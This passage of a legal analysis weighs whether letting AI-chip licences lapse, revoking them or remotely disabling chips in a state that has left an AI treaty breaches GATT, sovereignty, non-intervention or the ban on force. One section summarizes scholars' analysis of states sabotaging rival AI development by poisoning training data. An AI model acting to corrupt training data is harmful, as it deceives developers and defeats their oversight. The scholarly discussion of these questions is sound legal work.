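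A habit of renewing the licence gives State B a much weaker claim. In 2018 Bolivia argued that Chile's long record of talks had created a legitimate expectation that Chile would negotiate over access to the Pacific. The ICJ found no general principle of international law that turns such expectations into obligations. It also rejected Bolivia's claim of estoppel, which prevents a state from going back on a clear position that another state has relied on to its detriment. State B could easily show detriment, since it let its companies buy 100,000 chips, but it would have more trouble showing that State A had taken a clear position.

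Long practice between two states can occasionally create a legal right. In a 1960 case about passage across Indian territory between Portugal's enclaves, the ICJ accepted that more than a century of free passage had given Portugal a right to move civilians and goods. It refused to extend the right to soldiers and weapons, because they had always crossed by permission. Licence renewals look more like the military crossings, because a chip that needs new permission every month has no record of running freely, however often the vendor has renewed its licence.

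### Whether the length of the licence matters

A lapse gives State B's operators time to adjust if licences last 30 days, but if they last one hour, it stops all 100,000 chips within the hour, almost as fast as a command. With one-hour licences, the vendor's servers would automatically sign 2.4 million licences a day, and someone would have to change the servers' rules to make them stop, so it would be hard to describe the lapse as inaction.

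Still, no rule of international law sets a minimum term. If State A has no duty to renew, a short term does not create one, especially when buyers knew about it. If there is a duty, the term matters because a sudden cutoff does more harm and may itself breach the duty. The ICJ stressed how abrupt the 1985 embargo was when it found that the embargo had undermined the friendship treaty. As the term gets shorter, State A gains less in practice by letting a licence lapse instead of sending a command, and a court might be more tempted to treat the two alike.

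### Lapse, revocation and disablement compared

| Method | What could the operators count on? | Does a command enter State B? |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Use until the expiry date | No |
| Revocation | The rest of the current term, about 15 days on average | Yes, unless the chip itself fetches a list of cancelled licences |
| Reversible disablement | The rest of the current term | Yes |
| Permanent disablement | A chip that would work again under any future licence | Yes |

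State A can reverse a licence lapse, a revocation or a temporary disablement, but not a permanent disablement. Reversibility does not determine whether State A has breached an obligation, but it affects what State A owes afterwards and whether it could justify the act as a countermeasure. Countermeasures must, as far as possible, allow the state taking them to resume performing its obligations.

Unlike letting a licence lapse, revoking it or disabling the chip can take away an authorization the operator relied on. An operator who starts a 20-day job on a chip with 25 days left on its licence is specifically authorized to finish it. Revocation withdraws that authorization, and a state's freedom to stop trading does not clearly include a right to cancel permission it has already granted. The operator had less reason to rely on the licence if its terms reserved a right to cancel when a state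 left the treaty.

Sending a disabling command to a chip in State B raises the most serious problem, because it changes how a machine works on another state's territory. That could violate State B's sovereignty even if State A had no duty to renew the licence. The argument that State A's act is mere retorsion is therefore strong for letting a licence lapse, doubtful for revoking one and weak for both kinds of disablement.

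Other designs are harder to classify. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose offline licences alongside hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically. An automatic shutdown involves no command after State B leaves, but it may halt chips whose licences are still valid.

### Friendship treaties

State A may have promised trade to State B in a treaty that has nothing to do with AI. The United States, for example, had a friendship treaty with Nicaragua that guaranteed freedom of commerce and navigation between the two countries and required a year's written notice to end. The United States gave that notice only on the day President Reagan declared a trade embargo on Nicaragua, so the treaty was still in force when trade stopped. The International Court of Justice found by twelve votes to three that the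 embargo breached the treaty.

The court also rejected Nicaragua's argument that the friendship treaty ruled out every unfriendly act, since the treaty protected friendship only in the specific fields it covered. Cutting Nicaragua's sugar quota did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. Neither did ending US aid, which was voluntary and which US legislation had explicitly made subject to the president's view of Nicaragua's conduct. State A could compare its licences to that aid if State B knew from the start that they depended on membership of the AI treaty. State B would compare the complete loss of its chips to the embargo.

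State B gave 12 months' notice of leaving the AI treaty. If, on the same day, State A gave 12 months' notice to end the friendship treaty, both treaties would end together, and State A could then let the licence lapse without breaching either.

### GATT and services

This solution does not work for the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), because State A cannot end them for State B alone. If both states are members, GATT continues to apply between them after State B has left the AI treaty.

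Article XI of GATT forbids bans and restrictions on exports, other than duties and similar charges, whether imposed through export licences or "other measures". It clearly applies to a ban on selling new chips to State B. It applies less clearly to the chips already there, because State A has allowed their export and is refusing only to sign new licences for them. State B could argue that nobody will buy a chip that the seller's government can turn off, so the licence scheme restricts exports too. No WTO panel has decided this question.

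Article I requires a member to treat every other member's trade in like products as well as it treats any other country's. If State A renews licences in State C but not in State B, it plainly discriminates. But Article I also concerns products bound for another country and the rules for exporting them, so State B would again have to connect the licence to the original export.

State B might instead argue that the licence is a service. The WTO's services agreement, GATS, offers it little help, because GATS mainly protects foreign suppliers selling into a member's market. Here the supplier is State A's own vendor, and State B is the customer. A cloud company in State B that rents computing power to clients in State A might have a claim, since the shutdown severely impairs a foreign supplier's business in State A's market.

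### The security exceptions

If the lapse breaches GATT, State A will invoke Article XXI, which allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include a war "or other emergency in international relations" and trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. State A could rely on the second if State B's army used the chips.

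The 1956 friendship treaty also had a security exception, but it covered measures that *were* necessary, not those a party considered necessary, so the ICJ judged for itself whether the embargo was necessary. The United States had criticized the same Nicaraguan policies for four years, and nothing showed that they had become a threat in May 1985. State A would have a stronger case if it could point to something new, such as evidence of a dangerous training run in State B.

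Nicaragua also complained about the embargo under GATT. The United States agreed to a panel only on condition that the panel could not examine whether the US security claim was valid. According to the panel's report, GATT's *United States* (1986), Nicaragua argued that a small developing country could not threaten the United States, and that no state could rely on an emergency it had created. The United States answered that Article XXI left the question to its exclusive judgement. Because of the condition, the panel could not decide whether the United States was complying with GATT.

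A panel finally reviewed a security claim in *Russia: Traffic in Transit* (2019), after Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, and defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes did not qualify. Each state could define its own essential security interests, but it had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to be at least a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had been in crisis since 2014. *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) notes that the ruling rejected the US view that Article XXI is self-judging but left states substantial discretion.

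The test is harder to meet in peacetime. Switzerland and Turkey were among the countries that complained in 2018 about US duties on steel and aluminium, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the US security defence, finding that a worldwide surplus of metal was not an emergency in international relations. On this reasoning, a lawful withdrawal from an AI treaty would probably not be an emergency either, unless it came with a military crisis or credible evidence of serious danger.

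The United States rejected the metals rulings and appealed. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a panel report under appeal has no binding force. The United States still files such appeals. LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* (2026) reports one against a ruling circulated that January. State B could therefore win before a panel and still have no enforceable ruling.

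State B's one other option under GATT is to complain that a measure, though lawful, has taken away benefits it reasonably expected. In 1986 the United States accepted that invoking Article XXI does not rule out such a complaint. It also pointed out that the final remedy, permission to suspend trade obligations in return, was no use to Nicaragua because the embargo had already stopped all trade between the two countries.

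### China's complaint about chip export controls

The WTO complaint closest to a dispute over disabling chips is DS615, which China filed on 12 December 2022. It challenges US restrictions on exporting advanced chips, chip-making equipment and related services and technologies to China. According to USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China relies on Articles I, X and XI of GATT and on the WTO agreements on services, investment measures and intellectual property. *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reports China's argument that the United States was stretching the concept of national security.

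China could have requested a panel 60 days after filing its WTO complaint, but in January 2026 USTR still listed the dispute as pending, with no panel. The only steps USTR recorded were US replies in February 2023 to Russia and Taiwan, which had asked to join the consultations. In the reply to Taiwan, USTR reserved its position that WTO dispute settlement cannot review national security issues. According to Völkerrechtsblog, no panel had applied GATT to export controls on AI chips as of June 2026.

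South Korea earlier challenged Japan's export licensing for chemicals used to make chips but dropped the case in 2023 before any ruling. A ruling for China in DS615 would establish that Article XI covers the sale of new chips, but it would not necessarily help State B with the 100,000 chips it already has.

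## Sovereignty and the ban on intervention

State B can object to a shutdown on two grounds. It can claim that State A violated its *sovereignty* by acting on its territory without permission, and that State A committed a prohibited *intervention* by trying to force a decision that belongs to State B's government. Either claim can be true without the other. If State A's engineers halt one chip in State B for a minute to test the system, they act on State B's territory without coercing anyone. If State A stops signing licences, it sends nothing into State B but may put State B's government under enormous pressure. A licence lapse that breaks no promise and looks like retorsion must therefore still comply with the ban on intervention.

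### Power on another state's territory

The leading case on territory arose in August 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey had no right to try him. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ, ruled for Turkey by the casting vote of its president.

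The judges said that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty allows it. They added that, within its own territory, a state may apply its laws and courts to people, property and events abroad unless a rule forbids it, and that such a rule cannot be presumed.

A state's power to make laws often extends beyond its borders, but its power to enforce them, called *enforcement jurisdiction*, stops at the border. State A's parliament may forbid its vendor to sign licences for chips in State B, and may fine the vendor for disobeying, because the vendor is in State A. State A's police may not enter State B and unplug the servers. A disabling command falls between these cases because an official sends it from State A and the chips stop working in State B.

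According to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025), sovereignty prohibits a state from sending police into foreign territory, or conducting official investigations or otherwise exercising jurisdiction there. If State A halts chips because their operators have exceeded the treaty's training limits, it appears to be enforcing those limits in a country that no longer accepts them, even if none of its officials go there. But governments have not agreed on how far the principle applies online. The Dutch government, one of the firmest supporters of a sovereignty rule, has acknowledged that opinion is divided on what counts as exercising investigative powers across a border.

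### How much interference breaches sovereignty

The experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0 agreed unanimously that sovereignty is a rule in its own right, and they set it out in the manual's Rule 4: a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. They found it harder to say which operations do so. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 23*, part of the CCDCOE's online guide, they thought that a remote operation could breach the rule in three main ways:

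- **Physical damage or injury.** Most of the experts thought this was enough, though a few treated it as only one relevant factor.
- **Loss of functionality.** The experts agreed that a machine that no longer works counts as damaged, but not on how badly it must fail. Some proposed that the owner must have to reinstall the operating system or other software.
- **Governmental functions.** A state may not interfere with data or services that another government needs for its own functions, such as running elections. It may not take over such functions either, for example by enforcing its law there. Neither requires any damage.

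The experts could not agree on operations that cause less than this.

The rule protects territory, regardless of who owns the equipment on it. State B can therefore complain about all 100,000 chips in the running example, including the 40,000 owned by a State C company. State C has no sovereignty claim, because nothing happened on its territory.

### States that accept the rule and one that does not

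The Toolkit lists sixteen states that treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can breach, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Brazil and Iran. They differ on what counts as a breach. The Netherlands and Germany endorse the Tallinn Manual's approach. France has proposed a much stricter test, under which any unauthorized penetration of a state's systems is a breach, even if it does no harm.

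Recent statements have widened the range of state positions. Slovenia's position, published in 2026, counts even a temporary loss of functionality as a breach of sovereignty if the responsible state intended it. New Zealand says that only "significant harmful effects" on another state's territory breach sovereignty. It would consider the scale of the effects, the purpose of the operation and the nature of the target, and would allow minimally destructive measures against malicious cyber actors. State A might try to rely on that allowance, but State B's companies are not malicious actors merely because their government has left a treaty.

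Thailand's 2025 position is that sovereignty applies in full to cyber activities, and South Korea described its own view as close to Thailand's, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. China went further in July 2026, when its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced a principle of respect for "digital sovereignty" in *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) groups China with Russia as an advocate of strict national control.

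The United Kingdom rejects the sovereignty rule. In 2018 remarks reproduced by Just Security, Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, said he could not derive from the general principle of sovereignty a specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. The UK government confirmed this position in 2021 and added that any prohibition must be clearly established in custom or in a treaty. That requirement is close to the second principle in *Lotus*, while supporters of a sovereignty rule rely on the first.

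Gary Corn, a retired US Army colonel and former senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, defends the British view in *Punching on the Edges of the Grey Zone* (2020). He argues that international law has never contained a blanket rule against trespass by state agents, since states constantly send spies into one another's territory. He also disputes France's place on the list, because the French document came from the armed forces ministry and, in his view, never says that violating sovereignty breaches an obligation.

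Corn's point about spies is weaker for disabling chips than for gathering intelligence, because copying a file leaves it working, while a disabling command stops the machine. His count of states is also out of date. When he wrote, only the United Kingdom and the Netherlands had, in his judgment, taken a clear side. By July 2026, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), more than 100 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, alone or through bodies such as the African Union.

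Seventeen NATO members have published their own positions on how international law applies to cyber operations, and most allies treat sovereignty as a rule, according to *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, ComplexDiscovery's 2026 summary of a survey by two CCDCOE authors. The United States has given some support to the British view that sovereignty is not a rule in itself, which matters because the leading AI chip designer is American.

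If State A were the United Kingdom, it could claim to be a *persistent objector*, a state exempt from a new customary rule because it consistently opposed the rule while it was forming. State B would answer that the rule is the one in *Lotus*, applied to new equipment, so the objection came about ninety years too late. No court has ruled on either argument.

### A command compared with an unanswered request

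Suppose a chip in State B contacts the vendor's server in State A on the last day of its licence, and State A has decided that the chip should stop running. The server could not reply at all, return a signed refusal, or return a signed order that makes the chip shut down at once.

In judging whether State A has breached State B's sovereignty, who opened the connection matters less than whether State A's message changed how the chip behaved. If the server does not reply to the chip's request for a licence, nothing enters State B. A signed refusal does cross the border, but only in response to the chip's request, and the chip would have stopped that night anyway. The shutdown order is also a response to the chip's request, but it makes the chip do something it would not otherwise have done. A list of cancelled licences is closer to a shutdown order than to no reply, even if the chip fetches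 the list itself, because a chip with 15 days left on its licence stops when it reads the list.

State B's best argument against silence is that several states judge an operation by its effects. Its chips have stopped working, and State A intended this. State A can compare the lapse to an electricity exporter that stops supplying a neighbour. The neighbour's factories lose their functionality too, but the exporter has not acted on the neighbour's territory. The comparison is good as far as territory is concerned, though it does not answer a complaint about coercion. Since governments wrote their positions mainly with hacking in mind, any application of them to a withheld licence is argument by analogy:

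| Test | Licence runs out | Command that can be reversed | Command that destroys the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: unauthorized penetration | No breach | Breach, unless permission for the channel still holds | Breach, unless that permission extends to destruction |
| Slovenia: intended loss of functionality, even if temporary | Arguable | Breach | Breach |
| New Zealand: significant harmful effects | Arguable, if withholding a signature counts as cyber activity | Depends on the scale and duration | Breach for 100,000 chips |
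| Strict view among the Tallinn experts: owner must reinstall software | No breach | No breach if a second command restarts the chips | Breach, because of the physical damage |
| United Kingdom: no separate rule | No breach of sovereignty | No breach of sovereignty | No breach of sovereignty |

The table leaves out interference with governmental functions because that depends on what the chips are used for. If State B's tax authority or election commission rents some of them, a command that stops those chips could breach State B's sovereignty on the Tallinn experts' approach, even if the damage is slight. State A would also need to answer the charge that it had enforced the treaty inside State B. Its most natural answer is that State B consented to the switch when it joined the treaty, but this works only if that consent survived State B's withdrawal.

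### What counts as intervention

In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that an intervention is prohibited if it uses coercion and bears on a matter that a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. Lawyers call such matters the *reserved domain*.

Corn argues that the court's definition deserves limited weight because the facts involved force and the judges did not need to define intervention more broadly. But the court also held that giving the contras money was an intervention in Nicaragua's internal affairs, though not in itself a use of force, so intervention covers more than armed pressure.

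State B's AI policy falls within its reserved domain only to the extent that no international obligation restricts it. While State B is a party to the treaty, including during its 12 months' notice of withdrawal, it has promised to respect the training limits and cannot claim that training is a matter for it alone. Once the notice expires, it regains that freedom unless another treaty or a general rule restricts training. If State B withdrew improperly, State A will argue that State B never regained that freedom.

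A government that decides whether to permit, fund or limit AI training is making economic and security policy, and the ICJ listed the choice of an economic system among the matters a state may decide freely. State A might still object that a private company's training run is not a governmental matter. Slovenia, for instance, holds that the ban protects only inherently governmental matters. This objection is stronger against a claim about one company's chips than against a claim about the whole country's.

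### Pressure on the will and loss of control

The harder dispute is over what counts as coercion. On one view, a state coerces another when it tries to make the other government do something it would not have chosen. On another, it is enough to take away the other government's control of the matter, whatever that government wants or decides.

In a 2023 article in the *American Journal of International Law*, Marko Milanovic, a scholar of international law, distinguishes two kinds of coercion. In coercion as extortion, a state makes a demand and threatens or inflicts harm to have it met. In coercion as control, a state deprives another of its ability to control its own sovereign choices. Harriet Moynihan's 2019 report for Chatham House, a London think tank, focuses on the target state's will. As Corn summarizes it, states may not use pressure, successful or not, to overcome another state's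 free will in a matter reserved to that state. Corn sees merit in this view, but objects that Moynihan gives too little evidence that states accept such a broad rule, and that she may be proposing a change in the law.

Whether an operation counts as an intervention can depend on how coercion is defined. In the Cyber Law Toolkit's hypothetical *Scenario 20*, a foreign state encrypts the computers of public hospitals for three days, and the hospitals have to send urgent cases elsewhere. It is unclear what the attacker wanted the government to do. The attack is not an intervention if coercion means changing a state's behaviour, but it is one if coercion means depriving a state of control, because the government could not run its hospitals as it wished.

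### A shutdown meant to bring State B back

Suppose State A's president announces that the chips will stay off until State B rejoins the treaty. State B's argument that this is an intervention has three steps.

1. *State B is free to decide whether to rejoin.* This is the strongest step. Joining treaties is a central part of foreign policy, and the treaty itself allowed State B to leave.
2. *State A is trying to change that decision.* The president has said so. Without her statement, State B would need other evidence, such as diplomatic messages or an offer to restore the licences on the day it rejoins.
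3. *The pressure is coercive, not merely unwelcome.* This step is in serious doubt, because states press one another to change policy all the time.

The main obstacle to the third step is the ICJ's judgment in *Nicaragua*. Nicaragua argued that the end of US aid, the cut in its sugar quota and the trade embargo together systematically violated the ban on intervention. The ICJ held, with almost no reasoning, that it was unable to regard these economic measures as a breach. The United States openly wanted Nicaragua to change its policies, so a political demand backed by severe economic harm was not enough to establish a breach.

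State B could try to distinguish the embargo, which left Nicaragua free to use the machines it already owned and to look for other suppliers. State B would lose the use of its chips, and few firms could sell it replacements. It could also cite the UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which forbids economic measures to coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights. But the ICJ relied on that declaration in *Nicaragua* and still found that the embargo did not breach the ban on intervention. Recent national statements also favour State A. Slovenia says that sanctions are not coercion, and the United Kingdom lists economic sanctions among lawful unfriendly acts.

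Whether State A is coercing State B depends largely on what State B was entitled to expect. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether a proposal makes someone worse or better off than in the normal course of events. State A's proposal to let the chips run again if State B rejoins the treaty is an offer if only treaty members normally receive licences, but a threat if people normally go on using machines they have paid for. The treaty's terms could support either description, since negotiators could choose whether to say explicitly that a state that leaves will lose its licences.

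Under present law, a lapse intended to get State B to rejoin is probably not a prohibited intervention. A command sent for the same purpose is easier to challenge, because it is harder to describe as a refusal to deal and resembles the disruptive operations that states condemn. If State A destroys the chips, it can no longer offer to restore them, so the act looks more like punishment than pressure to rejoin.

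### A shutdown meant only to stop training

Now suppose State A does not care whether State B rejoins. It disables the chips to prevent a large training run. It makes no demand, since it does not need State B's agreement if the chips do not work.

On the extortion view, this may not be coercion, because State A has inflicted harm but has not used it to extract a decision. If State A instead offers to restore the chips once State B's government bans large training runs, it is making a demand, as in the previous case. Some versions of the view about behaviour would cover even the case without a demand, because forcing a state *not* to do something can also change its behaviour, and State B's government may itself have planned the run.

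On the control view, State B has a better argument here than when State A only wants it to rejoin the treaty, because State A has replaced State B's decision to permit training with its own. New Zealand states this view clearly, defining coercion as an intention to deprive a state of control over its sovereign functions and allowing the intention to be inferred from the effects. State A's narrower and perhaps more defensible purpose therefore does not make its legal position safer.

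State A can reply that State B has lost only a means of carrying out its policy. Every embargo denies a state some means, and the ICJ did not treat that as intervention. The strength of this reply depends on what other chips State B has. If it has 900,000 others that need no licence, losing 100,000 removes a tenth of its capacity and leaves its government in charge of AI policy. If it has no others, its government can still permit frontier training, but nobody there has the chips to do it. State B also has a weaker case than the state in the hospital scenario, because that state ran the hospitals itself, whereas these chips belong to companies.

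### The British examples

The British government adopted the control view partly because it had rejected a sovereignty rule. According to commentary in Lawfare, Suella Braverman, then Attorney General, proposed a broader reading of intervention because she was concerned that this rejection left the United Kingdom exposed to hostile cyber operations. In her May 2022 speech, *International Law in Future Frontiers*, she said that an intervention is unlawful if it is "forcible, dictatorial, or otherwise coercive" and deprives a state of its freedom of control over matters it may decide freely. She said it could be coercive even if nobody could identify a particular act that the state had been made to do or abandon.

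She gave examples from four sectors:

- in medicine, stopping hospital computers or disrupting the supply of essential medicines and vaccines;
- in energy, preventing power stations from operating or cutting off power to homes and banks;
- in the economy, disrupting the systems that support taxation, monetary policy, lending or insurance;
- in elections, changing the count or preventing voters from registering.

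Shutting down chips used only to train new models matches none of these. Shutting down all 100,000 chips could match at least one, if State B's banks run their lending systems on some of them or its hospitals depend on them. State A could reduce the risk by refusing licences only to the clusters that train large models, if its licensing system can distinguish them from other clusters.

Braverman framed each of her examples as a covert operation, whereas State A would probably announce a shutdown under a treaty. Openness does not make coercion lawful, but it does make the shutdown look more like a sanction, and Braverman treated sanctions as lawful in her speech. It is unclear under her theory how to classify an economic sanction that takes effect inside a computer. She also acknowledged that the precise boundaries of coercion had yet to crystallize.

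### Sabotage of a rival's AI development

Corn and the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen have examined whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development by cyber means, a closely related question. *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, summarizes a chapter they wrote for a 2024 book on big data and armed conflict. Their main example is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model learns the wrong things.

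Corn and Jensen think that data poisoning is unlikely to be a use of force, so they consider whether it is a prohibited intervention. Whether the data are private or public may affect whether they fall within China's reserved domain, but has little bearing on coercion. Coercion depends on the intended outcome, not on the corruption of the data itself. The operation may be coercive if the United States means to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. Corn and Jensen conclude that carefully designed sabotage could avoid breaking any rule of international law, though some operations might be unlawful interventions.

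This conclusion depends heavily on Corn's view of sovereignty. He and Jensen test sabotage against the bans on force and intervention, and conclude that no rule makes sabotage wrongful in itself. Under the French test, American operators would breach sovereignty as soon as they entered a Chinese system without permission. Slovenia would ask whether they intended a loss of functionality, which a poisoned data set might not cause because the computers would keep working.

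A shutdown through a built-in licence is easier to defend legally in one respect, because State A does not break into anything if it only lets the licence lapse. Corn and Jensen mention a comparable case from the 1980s, when, by their account, the United States supplied the Soviet Union with software that contained a hidden flaw and eventually caused a pipeline disaster. A treaty licence is also a weakness that the supplier built in, but the buyer agreed to it openly and can plan around it.

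In other respects a shutdown is harder to defend than sabotage. A general shutdown stops every chip, including those doing ordinary commercial work, whereas a saboteur can corrupt a single data set. Everyone also knows who caused the shutdown, while a victim of sabotage may never learn why its model performs badly. If State A has explained its purpose, State B does not have to infer the intended outcome, which Corn and Jensen consider the decisive factor. A public statement that the aim is to end frontier training in State B would be strong evidence that State A meant to take the decision about such training away from State B's government.

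## Whether a shutdown is a use of force

A finding that the shutdown was a use of force would be the most damaging one for State A. State A can try to excuse a breach of sovereignty or of a trade agreement as a countermeasure, but countermeasures may not involve force. It could not plead necessity either, because the core of the ban on force is a peremptory norm. If the force is grave enough, State B may respond with force.

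Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars states, in their international relations, from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. Customary law contains the same ban. The ICJ held in 1996 that the ban applies whatever weapon a state uses, so software can be a means of force. It is harder to decide what counts as force when no weapon is fired.

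### Why economic pressure is not force

The Charter does not define force, and Article 2(4) omits the word "armed", which appears in the preamble. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Brazil proposed extending the ban to economic measures, but the other delegations rejected the idea. When a UN committee drafted the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, some governments wanted force to include political and economic pressure that threatened a state's independence, but the declaration deals with economic coercion under the ban on intervention instead.

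State A can also cite Article 41 of the Charter, which lists the interruption of trade and of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" among measures that do not involve armed force. Later attempts to widen the concept of force have failed too. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) describes an argument that an oil embargo by OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, could justify a forcible response, but the argument failed to gain acceptance.

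A lapse that is only a refusal to deal falls outside Article 2(4), even if it bankrupts every AI company in State B. To establish a use of force, State B has to show that the shutdown was something other than economic pressure.

### Scale and effects

In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ used the phrase "scale and effects" to distinguish an armed attack from a mere frontier incident. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the phrase to the lower threshold of a use of force. Under its Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be one. For a chip shutdown, the question is whether governments would call it force if State A had used saboteurs or a missile to achieve the same result.

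The experts agreed that physical damage or injury is enough, according to Schmitt (2017), in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law*, who directed the Tallinn project. They could not agree on when an operation without such results qualifies, so they listed eight factors that governments might consider, based on an approach that Schmitt had proposed in 1999. The factors are meant to predict how governments will react and are not binding criteria. Five of them separate the four ways of stopping State B's chips:

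| Factor | Lapse | Revocation | Reversible disablement | Permanent disablement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | Lost use, no damage | Lost use, no damage | Lost use, no damage | 100,000 ruined chips |
| Immediacy | Spread over 30 days | When each chip registers the cancellation | At once | At once |
| Directness of cause and effect | Operators have time to adapt, which weakens the link to later harm | Direct | Direct | Direct |
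| Invasiveness | None | Moderate: a cancellation overrides a valid licence | High: a command halts the machine | High: a command destroys the machine |
| Presumptive legality | Strong, as with an embargo | Doubtful | Weak | Very weak |

The other three do not depend on the method. *Measurability* is high, since the vendor's records would show exactly which chips stopped. *State involvement* is high if a ministry gave the order. *Military character* is low if a trade ministry runs the operation and the chips train commercial models, but it rises if State A's cyber command sends the signal or State B's army uses the chips.

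Severity matters most, and simply adding up the factors would be a mistake. An ordinary trade embargo also involves the state heavily and has measurable effects, but it is not force. The experts thought that even a highly invasive operation was unlikely to be a use of force if it caused only inconvenience. On this approach, a lapse is not force, while permanent disablement probably is. Revocation and reversible disablement probably are not, unless stopping the chips causes serious harm elsewhere.

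### Stopping a system without breaking it

Governments disagree most about operations that leave the equipment intact but useless. CCDCOE's *Use of force* collects their positions. The United States asks whether the physical consequences resemble those of a bomb or a missile. Israel looks for expected physical damage, injury or death, though it accepts that the question may need revisiting as state practice develops. The United Kingdom requires effects the same as or similar to those of conventional means.

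Other governments have left open the possibility that an operation without physical effects could be a use of force. The Netherlands said in 2019 that it could not rule out treating an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact as force. In the same statement it quoted its advisers' view that suspending trade or freezing assets had never counted as force, so it presumably did not mean a plain embargo. France accepts that an operation without physical effects may qualify, and would look at who ordered it, how far it intruded, what it was meant to achieve and what it targeted. Norway gives the example of digital sabotage of a country's banking system that destabilizes the economy. Ireland includes significant impairment of the functioning of critical infrastructure.

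Supporters of this wider view can point out that force has never required damage. Graham's manual treats a missile that misses, and an invasion that nobody resists, as uses of force. But its drafters explain that such means would normally kill people or destroy property, and withholding signed licences from chips would not normally do either.

None of these governments has applied the wider view to a real case. As of 2022, the CCDCOE found only limited state practice supporting that view, and no state hit by a non-destructive operation had called it force. After objections, a UN working group dropped from its July 2025 report a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation becomes force, according to an August 2026 opinion article in the Emirati newspaper The National. State B could still argue that halting its chips was force, but governments that agreed would be going further than they have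 so far.

### The Stuxnet comparison

Stuxnet is the best-known case of software destroying another state's equipment. The program, discovered in 2010, infected computers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and altered the speed of the centrifuges, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges and was reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*.

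The Tallinn experts regarded Stuxnet as a use of force, and some thought it grave enough to be an armed attack. But no state publicly called it a use of force. Brazil said in 2021 that, as far as was generally understood, no state had ever claimed that a cyberattack breached the ban on the use of force.

That silence is weak evidence that Stuxnet was lawful. A government may have its own reasons for playing down a successful act of sabotage, and the states reportedly behind it did not officially admit to it. State B's adversary would probably have announced the shutdown, so State B would have much more reason to make the accusation.

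The comparison with Stuxnet helps State B only if State A permanently disables the chips. That would ruin a hundred times as many machines as Stuxnet did, and State B would have more trouble replacing them. Some of the experts saw Stuxnet as an armed attack because it damaged the centrifuges, but a lapse, a revocation or a reversible halt would not damage the chips.

### Hardware worth billions

At an assumed price of $30,000 each, State B's 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion to replace. If State A's agents had entered the data centres and smashed them with hammers, few governments would hesitate to call it force. Graham's drafters agreed that force resulting in non-trivial physical damage to property falls within Article 2(4), and the US position covers "significant destruction". Under an effects test, State A would have a weak argument that a blown fuse is too small and non-violent to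 count, because the chip has physically changed and will never work again. Destroying a single chip to test the system would be different, since in practice states do not treat every trivial incident as force.

The harder case is a state that lets the licences lapse and then destroys every signing key, which leaves the chips undamaged but useless. A government that requires physical damage would say that no force occurred, while France or the Netherlands might at least consider the economic loss. States drew the line between economic loss and physical destruction in 1945 and again in 1970, although an effects test that follows it looks arbitrary here, because destroying the chips would have a similar result.

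### Hospitals, power grids and deaths

If a hospital network in State B uses some of the chips to read scans and assign beds, and the national grid operator uses others to balance supply and demand, a shutdown would affect more than AI development. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* considers whether a state uses force when its intelligence services compromise the supply chain of an industrial control system and use it to cause prolonged blackouts abroad. A disabling command sent through a chip's built-in channel would be similar, except that State B knew about the channel. Norway and Ireland could treat a serious blackout as force even if it caused no physical damage. A government that requires physical effects would ask whether people died or equipment burned out.

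If people die, State B's argument becomes much stronger, but State B still has to connect the deaths to State A's act. Australia counts the "intended or reasonably expected" consequences of an operation, direct and indirect. State A might say that it meant only to stop AI training. Graham's drafters found no clear basis for saying that a state can breach Article 2(4) by accident or negligence, which would help State A if a faulty command halted the hospital's chips. That finding would help much less if State A deliberately halted all 100,000 chips after State B's health ministry had sent it a list of the ones hospitals relied on.

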